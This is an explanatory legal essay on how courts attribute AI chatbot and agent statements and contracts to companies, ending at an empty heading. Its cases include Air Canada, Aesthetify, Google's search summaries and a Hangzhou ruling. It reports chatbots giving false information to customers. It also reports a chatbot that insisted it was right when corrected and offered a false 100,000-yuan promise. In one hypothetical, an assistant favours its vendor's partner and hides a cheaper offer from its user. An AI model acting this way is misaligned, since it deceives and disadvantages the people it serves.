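# Is an AI agent a party, an instrument or an outsider in human transactions?

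## What do party, instrument and outsider mean in law?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task for someone. The term implies no legal status. Companies use AI agents to answer telephone calls and chat messages from customers, and individuals use them to shop, book travel and fill in forms. When one of these dealings goes wrong, the dispute falls under rules on contracts, false statements, eavesdropping or access to computers that legislators and judges made for people, companies and ordinary machines. Few of those rules mention AI agents, so courts mostly fit the system, or the company behind it, into an existing legal position, as a party to the dealing, an instrument of a party or an outsider.

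A party takes part in a contract or conversation in their own right and has the rights and duties that come with it. A woman who buys a bicycle from a neighbour is a party to the sale. She owes the price, and if the neighbour keeps the bicycle, she is the one who can sue.

An instrument is a thing through which a person acts, so that what the thing does counts as that person's act. If a buyer makes an offer by telephone, the offer is hers. A vending machine is a slightly harder case because its owner doesn't know of each sale as it happens, but the sale is still the owner's. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, extends this view to AI in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can copy into their own statutes. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". UNCITRAL also kept the word "decision"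 out of one article to avoid implying that the software has a will of its own.

An outsider is neither a party nor a party's instrument. Statutes and courts usually say "third party". The standard example is a stranger on the telephone line. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a case about a participant who taped a call, California's Court of Appeal reasoned that people on a call always know that the other side is listening, and that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had asked a lawyer to listen on an extension telephone while she talked to her husband. The Supreme Court of California accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks betrayal afterwards, but it saw a substantial difference between later repetition and letting an unannounced second listener, whether a person or a device, hear the words at once.

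However, the court noted in the same judgment that California's privacy statute had long prohibited one participant from recording a conversation without the other's consent. Being a party to a conversation is therefore a defence to a charge of eavesdropping, but may not be a defence to a charge of secret recording.

### Legal persons

Only a legal person can be a party. A legal person, usually a human being or an organisation, can hold rights and owe duties under the law. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. The bundle commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name, but it varies between legal persons. A company, for example, can own property but cannot marry. Legal systems create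 the category and can extend it. Indian law has given a form of personality to temples, and New Zealand has given one to a river.

A company is a legal person without a body, so it acts through its directors and staff, who can be personally liable for some of what they do in its name. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat this tie to identifiable humans as what keeps corporate personality enforceable. They also report that no AI system has legal personhood.

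It follows that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent. Anyone with a complaint has to bring it against a human being or an organisation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, built its July 2026 legal statement on that premise. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, covers harm that nobody intended. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, English law can generally deal with such harm without a new regime, by allocating responsibility among the people and companies involved. Some writers would rather give AI systems a legal status of their own, but no court can treat them as having one today.

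To decide whether "the AI" was a party to a conversation, a judge has to ask whether the company that runs the software was taking part, helping someone else take part, or listening in.

### Whose act was it, and must that person pay?

Finding the responsible person takes two steps, which people often confuse. The first is attribution, which means treating an act or statement as a particular person's. The second is deciding liability, which means whether that person must pay or face some other legal consequence for it.

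UNCITRAL's model law deliberately separates attributing an action to someone from deciding its legal consequences, which it leaves to other law. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under the guide to the model law, this is the person with the strongest link to the action in all the circumstances, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who gained from the result, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. The person need not have known about the individual operation, and an unexpected result does not undo attribution.

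(The word has an older and narrower use, which can confuse. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce used "attribution" for the question whether the named sender of a message really sent it, as against an impostor. The newer text concerns a person as against a machine.)

An example from the Law Commission shows that a statement can be attributed to a company without making the company guilty of an offence. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money, and it sends them without any human check. Even if the law treats these statements as the company's own, the English offence of misleading investors also requires that the company knew they were false or was reckless about it. A prosecutor may struggle to prove either when no employee read the messages, so the company may escape conviction.

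Someone who had no part in a transaction can also be liable. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, a retailer sold the bottle, but the producer had to answer the negligence claim. A company several steps behind an AI conversation could be liable in the same way. Whether it should be is much less clear, because the Law Commission considers it unsettled what duties each firm in an AI supply chain owes to the people at the end of the chain.

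Blycha and colleagues divide the problem further, though they want a public registry of AI agents and so have an interest in showing a gap. Besides the person for whom an agent acts and the person liable for loss, they ask about authority, legal capacity, the rights and obligations that the act creates, and how anyone could enforce them. Their list is a good reason not to treat "who is responsible?" as one question.

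### The people and companies behind an AI conversation

A customer who talks to an AI system hears one voice. Several organisations may stand behind it.

The deployer is the company or individual that uses the system in its own dealings. An airline with a chatbot is a deployer. So is a traveller who sends an AI assistant to book a flight, although people more often call the traveller the user. The vendor supplies the deployer with the finished product, such as a voice assistant. The model maker trained the AI model that produces the replies, and may also be the vendor. The counterparty is whoever the deployer is dealing with.

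The Law Commission describes a longer chain, which runs from collecting training data, through building and adapting a model, to testing, release and monitoring. A different firm may do each job, possibly in a different country. The Commission's example of a product containing a model is a customer-service application, which also needs a good deal of ordinary software to work. UNCITRAL changed its assumptions because of this division of work. In its earlier texts, it assumed that the contracting parties ran their systems themselves or had someone run them on their behalf. In the new one, it assumes that they may rent systems from other companies and have little control over the programming.

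These background companies can have interests of their own. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the company that supplies it has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai also point out that a counterparty needs to know who stands behind an agent to decide whether to do business at all.

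What each company receives depends on how the product works. On a typical AI-answered call, the telephone network carries the caller's voice to the vendor's computers, where software turns the speech into text. The vendor's system sends that text to the model, along with the deployer's instructions ("you answer calls for this hotel; check-in starts at three") and any facts it has looked up, such as prices and free rooms. The model returns a text reply, and other software turns it into speech for the caller. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, without these conversions.

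A caller can't tell from the call which companies receive their words, or how those companies keep and use them. The words also reach the model maker if the model runs on its computers, but they don't have to if the vendor runs the model on its own machines. The vendor may keep the recording, the transcript, or both, and may pass copies to the deployer. Contracts and settings determine how long each company keeps the material and whether it may use the material to improve its products.

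To use a website, the assistant opens a page in the user's browser or in a browser on the vendor's computers. It sends the page's text or a picture of the page to the model. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a button or type a date. The software carries it out and repeats the process with the new page. If the user has logged in, the page may show her address, past orders and saved cards, which can also be sent to the model. The website's owner receives page requests that may look much like a person's.

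### A hotel booking

A hypothetical hotel booking brings these roles together. A guest asks her AI assistant to book a room, and the assistant telephones the hotel. A voice AI answers. The hotel gets it from a vendor, whose product runs on a model that another company made and operates. The room costs $180 a night, but the hotel's AI quotes $18. It also says that the guest may cancel free of charge, which the hotel does not allow for that room. The guest's assistant accepts the booking, and no human has spoken on either side of the call.

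| Role | On the guest's side | On the hotel's side |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The guest, who is also the user | The hotel |
| Vendor | The company that supplies her assistant | The company that supplies the voice AI |
| Model maker | Her vendor or another company | Another company |
| Counterparty | The hotel | The guest |

The Law Commission describes a traveller's AI agent that finds a room, negotiates the price with a hotel's AI agent and books it, with little or no human involvement. It calls this example seemingly innocuous. The case here closely resembles it but adds a wrong price and a false promise, which cause problems.

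The first question is whether there is a contract and, if so, whether it binds the hotel to $18. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a share-offering document quoted by Blycha and colleagues that the law is unclear on whether an AI agent's actions bind its user or the business that deploys it. The second question is who is responsible for the promise. If the guest cancels and the hotel charges her despite the promise, the hotel, the vendor or the model maker may have to answer for the false statement.

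A third dispute is whether the vendor and the model maker listened to the call lawfully, since both companies' computers received every word. The same question arises about the guest's assistant, which brought at least one more company onto the hotel's line.

### Why one system can have several classifications

A judge classifies a person or thing in order to apply a particular rule, and rules have different aims. A court therefore wouldn't give the hotel's voice AI a single classification for all purposes.

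The best-known statement of the idea is in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*, a 1995 company law appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London. Two investment managers had used their employer's position to buy 49% of a listed company. New Zealand law required anyone who built up a stake of more than 5% to disclose it. The employer, Meridian, had disclosed nothing, and whether it had broken the law depended on whether it "knew" of the purchase. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying, and that it would fail if a company could escape it by keeping its board uninformed. The knowledge of the managers who made the purchase therefore counted as Meridian's. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, identifies the single question behind all such rules: whose act, knowledge or state of mind was "for this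 purpose" meant to count as the company's?

The answer in *Meridian* might have been different under a different rule. A lawyer who negotiates a settlement can bind the client as a legal agent (a person who agrees to act for another and under that other's control). Under California's privacy statute, the same lawyer is an outsider when listening silently to that client's telephone call on an extension. *Meridian* concerned employees, but its reasoning carries over easily enough to software.

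In a contract dispute involving the hotel's voice AI, a judge has to decide whose offer the guest's side accepted, and the vendor that operates the AI may matter little. An eavesdropping statute protects people from listeners they don't know about, so the vendor is central to a case under that statute. Calling the voice AI the hotel's instrument in the contract dispute doesn't settle the eavesdropping case, in which the court is also classifying the vendor rather than its software.

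Most judges have adopted Lord Hoffmann's flexible approach, Oxford Law Blogs (2021) reports, but it can be criticised for making outcomes hard to predict and giving litigants too little guidance. This may be one reason why appeals on the point keep coming. Lord Sumption, in the 2015 case *Bilta v Nazir*, preferred rules of attribution that, with an exception, stay the same whatever the context. In practice, a business that deploys AI, such as the hotel with its telephone system, has to ask its lawyers about the system's legal status separately for each law that the call might break.

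## Does a company answer for what its chatbot tells a customer?

Courts have begun to decide cases that resemble the hotel's false promise of free cancellation. A Canadian tribunal and a German court each ruled against a company whose chatbot had given false information about the company's own services. A Chinese court ruled for a company whose chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Much of the difference comes from the facts and what each claimant asked for, but the judges also disagreed about how far people may trust a machine.

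### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip.

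Moffatt bought a C$794.98 ticket for the next day and, a few days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides never agreed on a refund.

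The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses by. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care over the accuracy of its statements because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
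- **Negligence.** The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it didn't explain why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
- **Resulting loss.** The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

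The negligence finding has the least support. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. The tribunal seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's weak explanation for it.

Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages look C$20 too low because two additions in the decision are each out by C$10 in the airline's favour. Although the claim was about a false statement and not a broken promise, the award meant that Moffatt paid roughly the fare the chatbot's answer had led them to expect.

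Air Canada also failed to prove several points that might have helped it. It relied on its tariff, the standard terms for carrying passengers, but never produced the relevant part. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380. It wanted to deduct a C$200 goodwill coupon, but could not show that Moffatt had accepted the offer.

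The case is best known for the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though Air Canada may never have used those words. The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, paraphrased this as suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) restates the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a third party.

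The airline's actual argument is also odd, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work. The airline may have been thinking of a clause in the tariff that excluded this liability, but Rivers could not apply a clause he had not seen. His own reasoning on attribution takes only a few sentences. He found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

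This reasoning does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as Canada's first online quasi-judicial tribunal. It handles claims of up to C$5,000, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions, without an oral hearing.

### The false specialists in Germany

Aesthetify, a German company, sells beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On April 3, 2025, a visitor to its website asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles don't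 exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on May 12, 2026, and the association has published the judgment.

Aesthetify had a better defence than Air Canada. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had chosen any particular answer. An outside firm had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, trained it only on the company's website texts and lists of common questions. Those texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications, so the company argued that it could not have foreseen the error.

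The judges held that the answers were nevertheless the company's own conduct. They relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from a customer's inputs. That court had treated the contracts as the work of the company behind the software, even though no person took part in preparing each one. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the earlier software drew on text people had written in advance, but they didn't think the difference mattered. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website, was responsible for running it, and could influence how it replied.

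The judges took Aesthetify's later changes to the chatbot as proof of this influence. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The judges concluded that the chatbot was only a technical means by which the company communicated with patients.

Aesthetify also asked the court to apply a more lenient standard that German law uses for businesses such as online marketplaces, which are liable for a seller's false advertising only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The court refused because that standard applies only when a third party is the wrongdoer. The chatbot was not a third party, so Aesthetify had committed the violation itself.

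The repair is good evidence that Aesthetify could block an error it knew about, but weaker evidence that it could have predicted one. The ability to block a known error may be enough for attribution, since UNCITRAL's model law does not require foresight either. But nearly every deployer can add an instruction or a filter, and so would meet the Hamm test. The German law firm Härting warns that companies will probably learn of many violations only after the chatbot has given the faulty answer.

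Aesthetify's lack of foresight mattered little because the association had asked for an injunction, a court order to stop, which protects people in the future. The claimant has to show an unlawful act and a risk that it will happen again, but not that anyone was careless. German courts presume the risk of repetition from the first violation. Fixing the chatbot did not remove that presumed risk, because Aesthetify had refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the false statements recurred.

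Fault becomes relevant if the company disobeys the court's order, because the court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. A claim for damages under the same act would also require intent or negligence. At that stage, Aesthetify owed €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case.

The judges thought the company would have lost under the marketplace standard too. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff, so it should have expected the question and tested the chatbot's answer. The court left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

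The judgment may be overturned. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions of attribution were new. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, and DLA Piper described the case as on appeal.

### Google's search summaries

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich applied similar reasoning to the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. In LG München I (2026), two related publishing companies complained about the summary shown when someone searched for one company's name and the German word for "scam", a search that Google's search box suggested. The summary answered "yes" and described dishonest practices, apparently because the AI had confused the publishers with other businesses. None of the linked pages connected the publishers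 with those businesses.

The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that its sources did not contain. The court rejected Google's argument that the company was only displaying other people's information. The publishers could therefore obtain an interim injunction against most of the summary without proving fault. Users could follow the links and check, but the court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article gives a different account.

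### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Chinese case concerned a general-purpose chatbot that ran on its developer's own model. In June 2025 a man asked it about a university. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he was helping a sibling apply. The chatbot gave false information about a campus. When the man corrected and rebuked it, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's official admissions information, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

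The court must have ruled by late December 2025. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, report that it published a notice about the case on December 29, 2025. The notice's title already described the judgment as legally effective, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, which is when news outlets reported it. The judgment itself was still not public in February 2026.

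The user made two claims, and the court rejected them for different reasons. He argued that the company owed him money because its chatbot had promised it. For that he needed a declaration of intent, meaning a statement by which someone undertakes a legal obligation. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report from China's *People's Court Daily* on the country's first tort suit over an AI "hallucination", give the court's four reasons for finding none:

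1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make the promise itself. Nor could it be the company's "agent, representative, or messenger", in CTILS's translation. An agent makes declarations for someone else, a representative acts as the organisation, and a messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has made.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey a promise of its own.
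3. Social attitudes and business customs did not give the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. The company had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason can't settle the matter alone, since people also make binding promises through instruments such as telephones. The second reason is more important because it leaves room for an AI system to be such an instrument if the company uses it to express its own intentions. This developer, however, was offering a conversation program to the public. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions another such promise, in which an AI system offered to sign up a Chinese security guard's poetry for 100,000 yuan and proposed a date for the signing, but nothing came of it.

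The user also claimed that the false information had harmed him. He would not have to prove fault against the maker of a defective product, but the court classified the chatbot as a service and required him to prove that the provider was at fault. It reasoned that such a chatbot has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, and that wrong information is not usually very dangerous. It also said that the provider has limited ability to foresee or control the answers, and that stricter liability could hold back the industry.

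The court then said that a careful provider must strictly screen out illegal and harmful content and use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning when important interests are at stake. The court found no fault on the developer's part. According to Song and Wu, the developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

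The court also found no loss. The user said that he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money checking the information, but he produced no evidence of either, and it did not believe that the false answer had affected his decision.

### Why did the Chinese developer win?

The four rulings differ in several respects at once.

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Google | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
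| Use of the system | Customer service | Customer service | Search summaries on any subject | Conversation on any subject |
| Remedy sought | Damages | Order to stop | Interim order to stop | Damages |
| Fault required | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss proved | Yes | Not required | Not required | No |
| Warning about errors | None mentioned | None mentioned | None in the summary | In three places |

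The man in Hangzhou would probably have lost in British Columbia as well. He had told the chatbot it was wrong before it offered him the money, so he can hardly claim to have trusted it. Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought two tickets and could show what they cost. The two outcomes are therefore easy to reconcile on reliance and loss.

Moffatt's prospects in Hangzhou are harder to judge. CTILS reports that the Chinese court considered it technically unrealistic for a provider to check every answer when users may ask about anything. An airline can't make that argument about its own refund rules, because it knows them and can expect customers to ask about them. A Chinese court might also accept that an airline uses its chatbot as a tool to tell customers its terms. The difference between a company's own service desk and a general-purpose chatbot therefore seems to explain the results best,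 though no court has compared the two directly.

The Hamm and Hangzhou courts disagree about what counts as control. The Hamm court attributed the chatbot's answers to Aesthetify because the company could influence the chatbot. The Hangzhou court stressed how little a provider can foresee and control, even though the Chinese developer had trained its own model and presumably had more technical influence than a beauty clinic that hired an outside firm.

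The Munich case is an even better test, because Google's summaries also cover any subject. Google still lost, partly because the publishers wanted the statements to stop and did not ask for damages. They were also bystanders who had agreed to nothing, whereas someone who uses a chatbot has seen its warnings and accepted its terms. The publishers had also reported the error to Google, and the court thought Google could have compared the summary with its source pages.

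### Is this strict liability?

DLA Piper sees signs that courts are "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites, meaning that the companies must pay for harm even if they weren't careless. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press overview, likewise describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for invented answers.

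This is correct for injunctions, but the consequences are mild. The company has to stop making the false statement and pay a few hundred euros for a warning letter, but it doesn't have to compensate anybody. Attribution only rules out the defence that someone or something else made the statement. The company can't blame the vendor either, because the Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for the outside firm's work on the chatbot. The company may be able to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract, but this doesn't concern the customer.

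In a claim for damages such as Moffatt's, the customer has to prove carelessness. A wrong answer about the company's own prices or staff may be nearly enough proof, unless the company can show how it tested and monitored the chatbot. Air Canada provided no such evidence, so we don't know whether good records would have changed the outcome. Records should help most when the customer's question was unusual, because proper testing would usually have caught an error on an obvious question. The Hamm court made this point about specialist titles. Even the Hangzhou court was strict about some content. Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua University law professor whose comments Song and Wu include, reads the judgment as making providers answerable whenever a chatbot produces prohibited material. For accuracy, they only have to make reasonable efforts.

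Two rulings, one from a small-claims tribunal and the other not final, are also little evidence of a trend. In mid-June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. The closest cases it found alleged that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether Google is liable. The case concerns defamation, so Starbuck's position is closer to the Munich publishers' than to Moffatt's.

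### Would a disclaimer help?

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In these four cases, a warning is known to have helped only the Chinese developer, and the court also required the developer to show that it used standard methods to reduce errors. CTILS adds that the court expected more of services in sensitive fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

The effect of a disclaimer depends on the legal claim. In a negligent misrepresentation case, it may make the customer's reliance less reasonable. Under unfair-competition law, it might prevent an average consumer from being misled. It would do little for claimants like the Munich publishers, who are harmed by what other people read.

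Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and will check what they are told, which is close to relying on a disclaimer. The Hamm judges rejected this argument. They believed that many consumers trust a computer's answer precisely because they think machines make fewer errors than people, and added that the company would otherwise hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to its customers. The Munich court reasoned similarly that the summaries would lose much of their value if users had to check every link.

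In a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, the Hangzhou judge Xiao took the opposite view, that people should treat these systems as aids for writing and looking things up, and verify the answers before deciding anything. This is partly a factual dispute about what ordinary people believe, and the Hamm judges cited no survey or experiment to support their side. As more people get used to chatbots and their errors, courts may come to expect them to check more.

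For now, a general warning about a company's customer service chatbot looks like weak protection, because the company is inviting customers to ask the chatbot questions while telling them not to rely on its replies. Air Canada's link was arguably better than a warning because it led to the correct rule, but it still didn't protect the airline. A specific notice next to the answer, such as a notice that only staff can approve refunds, would give the customer a clearer reason to wait. Contract terms might help too. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's tariff defence for lack of proof, without deciding whether such a term would have worked.

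In the hotel booking, only the guest's AI assistant received the promise of free cancellation, and it accepted the booking. A court would have to decide whether the assistant's reliance counts as the guest's, a question none of these courts faced. It may be unreasonable to expect a grieving traveller to check an airline's website twice, but that is less clear for software that could have compared the promise with the terms on the hotel's website in a few seconds.

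## Can an AI system make a contract, and whom does it bind?

In the hotel example, if the promise of free cancellation is a term of the guest's contract with the hotel, she can enforce it without proving that she or her assistant relied on it or that anyone was careless. But she does have to show that the hotel agreed to it. Nobody at the hotel knew about the booking, and the two AI systems that handled it are not legal persons, so neither can agree to anything in its own right.

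This question arose with other machines long before AI. Judges and legislators have mostly answered it by disregarding anyone's private thoughts and treating the machine's output as the act of the person who uses it.

### Agreement without a meeting of minds

Common-law courts generally apply the objective theory of contract, under which a person agrees to whatever a reasonable counterparty would take their words and conduct to mean. This test is less demanding than the "meeting of minds" that people often describe. Suppose a man offers his bicycle to a neighbour for $80 while secretly hoping that she will refuse. He has sold it if she accepts, but not if she can tell that he is joking, because the test protects only a reasonable understanding.

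The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Its drafters' comments quote a standard American definition of agreement as "a manifestation of mutual assent". A manifestation is something the other side can observe, so the hotel could offer a price of $18 without having had that price in mind. But the offer must still come from the hotel, and the objective theory alone doesn't explain why a machine's words should count as the hotel's.

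### The car park and the insurance computer

In 1964 Francis Thornton drove into an automatic car park in London that had no attendant. A notice outside gave the charges and warned that owners parked at their own risk. As he reached the entrance, a traffic light turned green and a machine issued a ticket. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed on the premises, which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. When Thornton returned for his car, he was severely injured in an accident for which the trial judge held the company half to blame.

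In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), a car park company relied on its conditions and lost in the England and Wales Court of Appeal. Lord Denning explained how a machine's owner can make a contract without being there. The owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. Thornton accepted by driving up to the entrance and turning the light green. The ticket came too late to add conditions, since a customer can't hand it back to a machine and walk away, as they could in theory with a booking clerk.

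Only Lord Denning gave this analysis. The other two judges did not decide exactly when the contract was formed, but agreed with him that the company had given too little notice of the condition. None of the three doubted that there was a contract, although no employee had dealt with Thornton on the way in. The company could not credibly dispute this, because it wanted the machine's ticket to count as a contractual document.

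The comparison with AI is imperfect because the car park's owner had set the price and put it on a notice before Thornton arrived, whereas the hotel's voice AI came up with $18 during the call.

A dispute over an insurer's computer comes closer, because the computer did something the company didn't want. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed for non-payment. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent and told the agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when the payment had arrived. The computer, which had no record of either, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, about 44 minutes before the accident.

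State Farm argued that an "unyielding and unimaginative" computer had done this and that the company had never chosen to cover the accident. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument, writing that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault" (*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst*, 1972).

The case supports a narrower rule than that line suggests. The legal question was waiver, deliberately giving up a known right. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the notice went out, and the company then took more than a month to tell Bockhorst that he had no cover. The judges could therefore point to human errors. They also assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct. But a language model can quote a price that nobody entered, without any employee having made an identifiable mistake. *Bockhorst*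 is a useful analogy for such a dispute, but it doesn't decide it.

### How UETA treats a program that makes a deal

According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which doesn't require a human error. UETA applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. A hotel that answers its telephone with a voice AI and a guest who books through an AI assistant would probably meet that condition.

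Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or another automated means, that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records or performances without an individual's review or action. The hotel's voice AI easily fits this definition. If the guest's assistant had shown her the terms and waited for her approval, her side of the deal would look more like an ordinary online purchase. Section 2 also defines a transaction as taking place between two or more persons, and its list of persons covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities. A program isn't on the list, so under UETA it can help to make a contract but can't be a party to one.

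Section 9 supplies the link that the objective theory lacks. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. It gives three examples of a purchase order that belongs to the buyer:

- The buyer types their name on an emailed order.
- An employee with authority types the buyer's name.
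- The buyer's computer issues the order automatically when stock information falls within limits that the buyer has set.

The drafters admitted that this may look obvious. They included it to make sure that nobody ascribes the order to the machine.

Under Section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* adopts the model act's rules on both points. The rules provide only that a contract "may be formed" in these ways, so not every exchange between programs is a contract. They leave a contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

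### Did the drafters foresee AI agents?

In a comment on the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". They had in mind programs that could act only within preset instructions, but they thought it conceivable that, within the statute's useful life, AI developments would produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, on computers that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. If such programs appeared, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new capabilities.

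The more natural reading of the comment is that courts can bring newer programs within the statute's definition, in which case sections 9 and 14 apply to them as well. A deployer might instead argue from the comment that an autonomous AI is no longer a tool, so its deals no longer bind the user. That argument is hard to reconcile with the statute, because the definition already covers programs that people use "independently" and does not require preset instructions. But the comment is an aid to interpretation, and a judge could read it differently.

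E-SIGN, the 2000 federal statute on electronic signatures, has a similar rule. A court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute leaves attribution to other law, which in most states is UETA. New York's electronic-signature law doesn't expressly mention electronic agents, and Proskauer thinks a court there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA.

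### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

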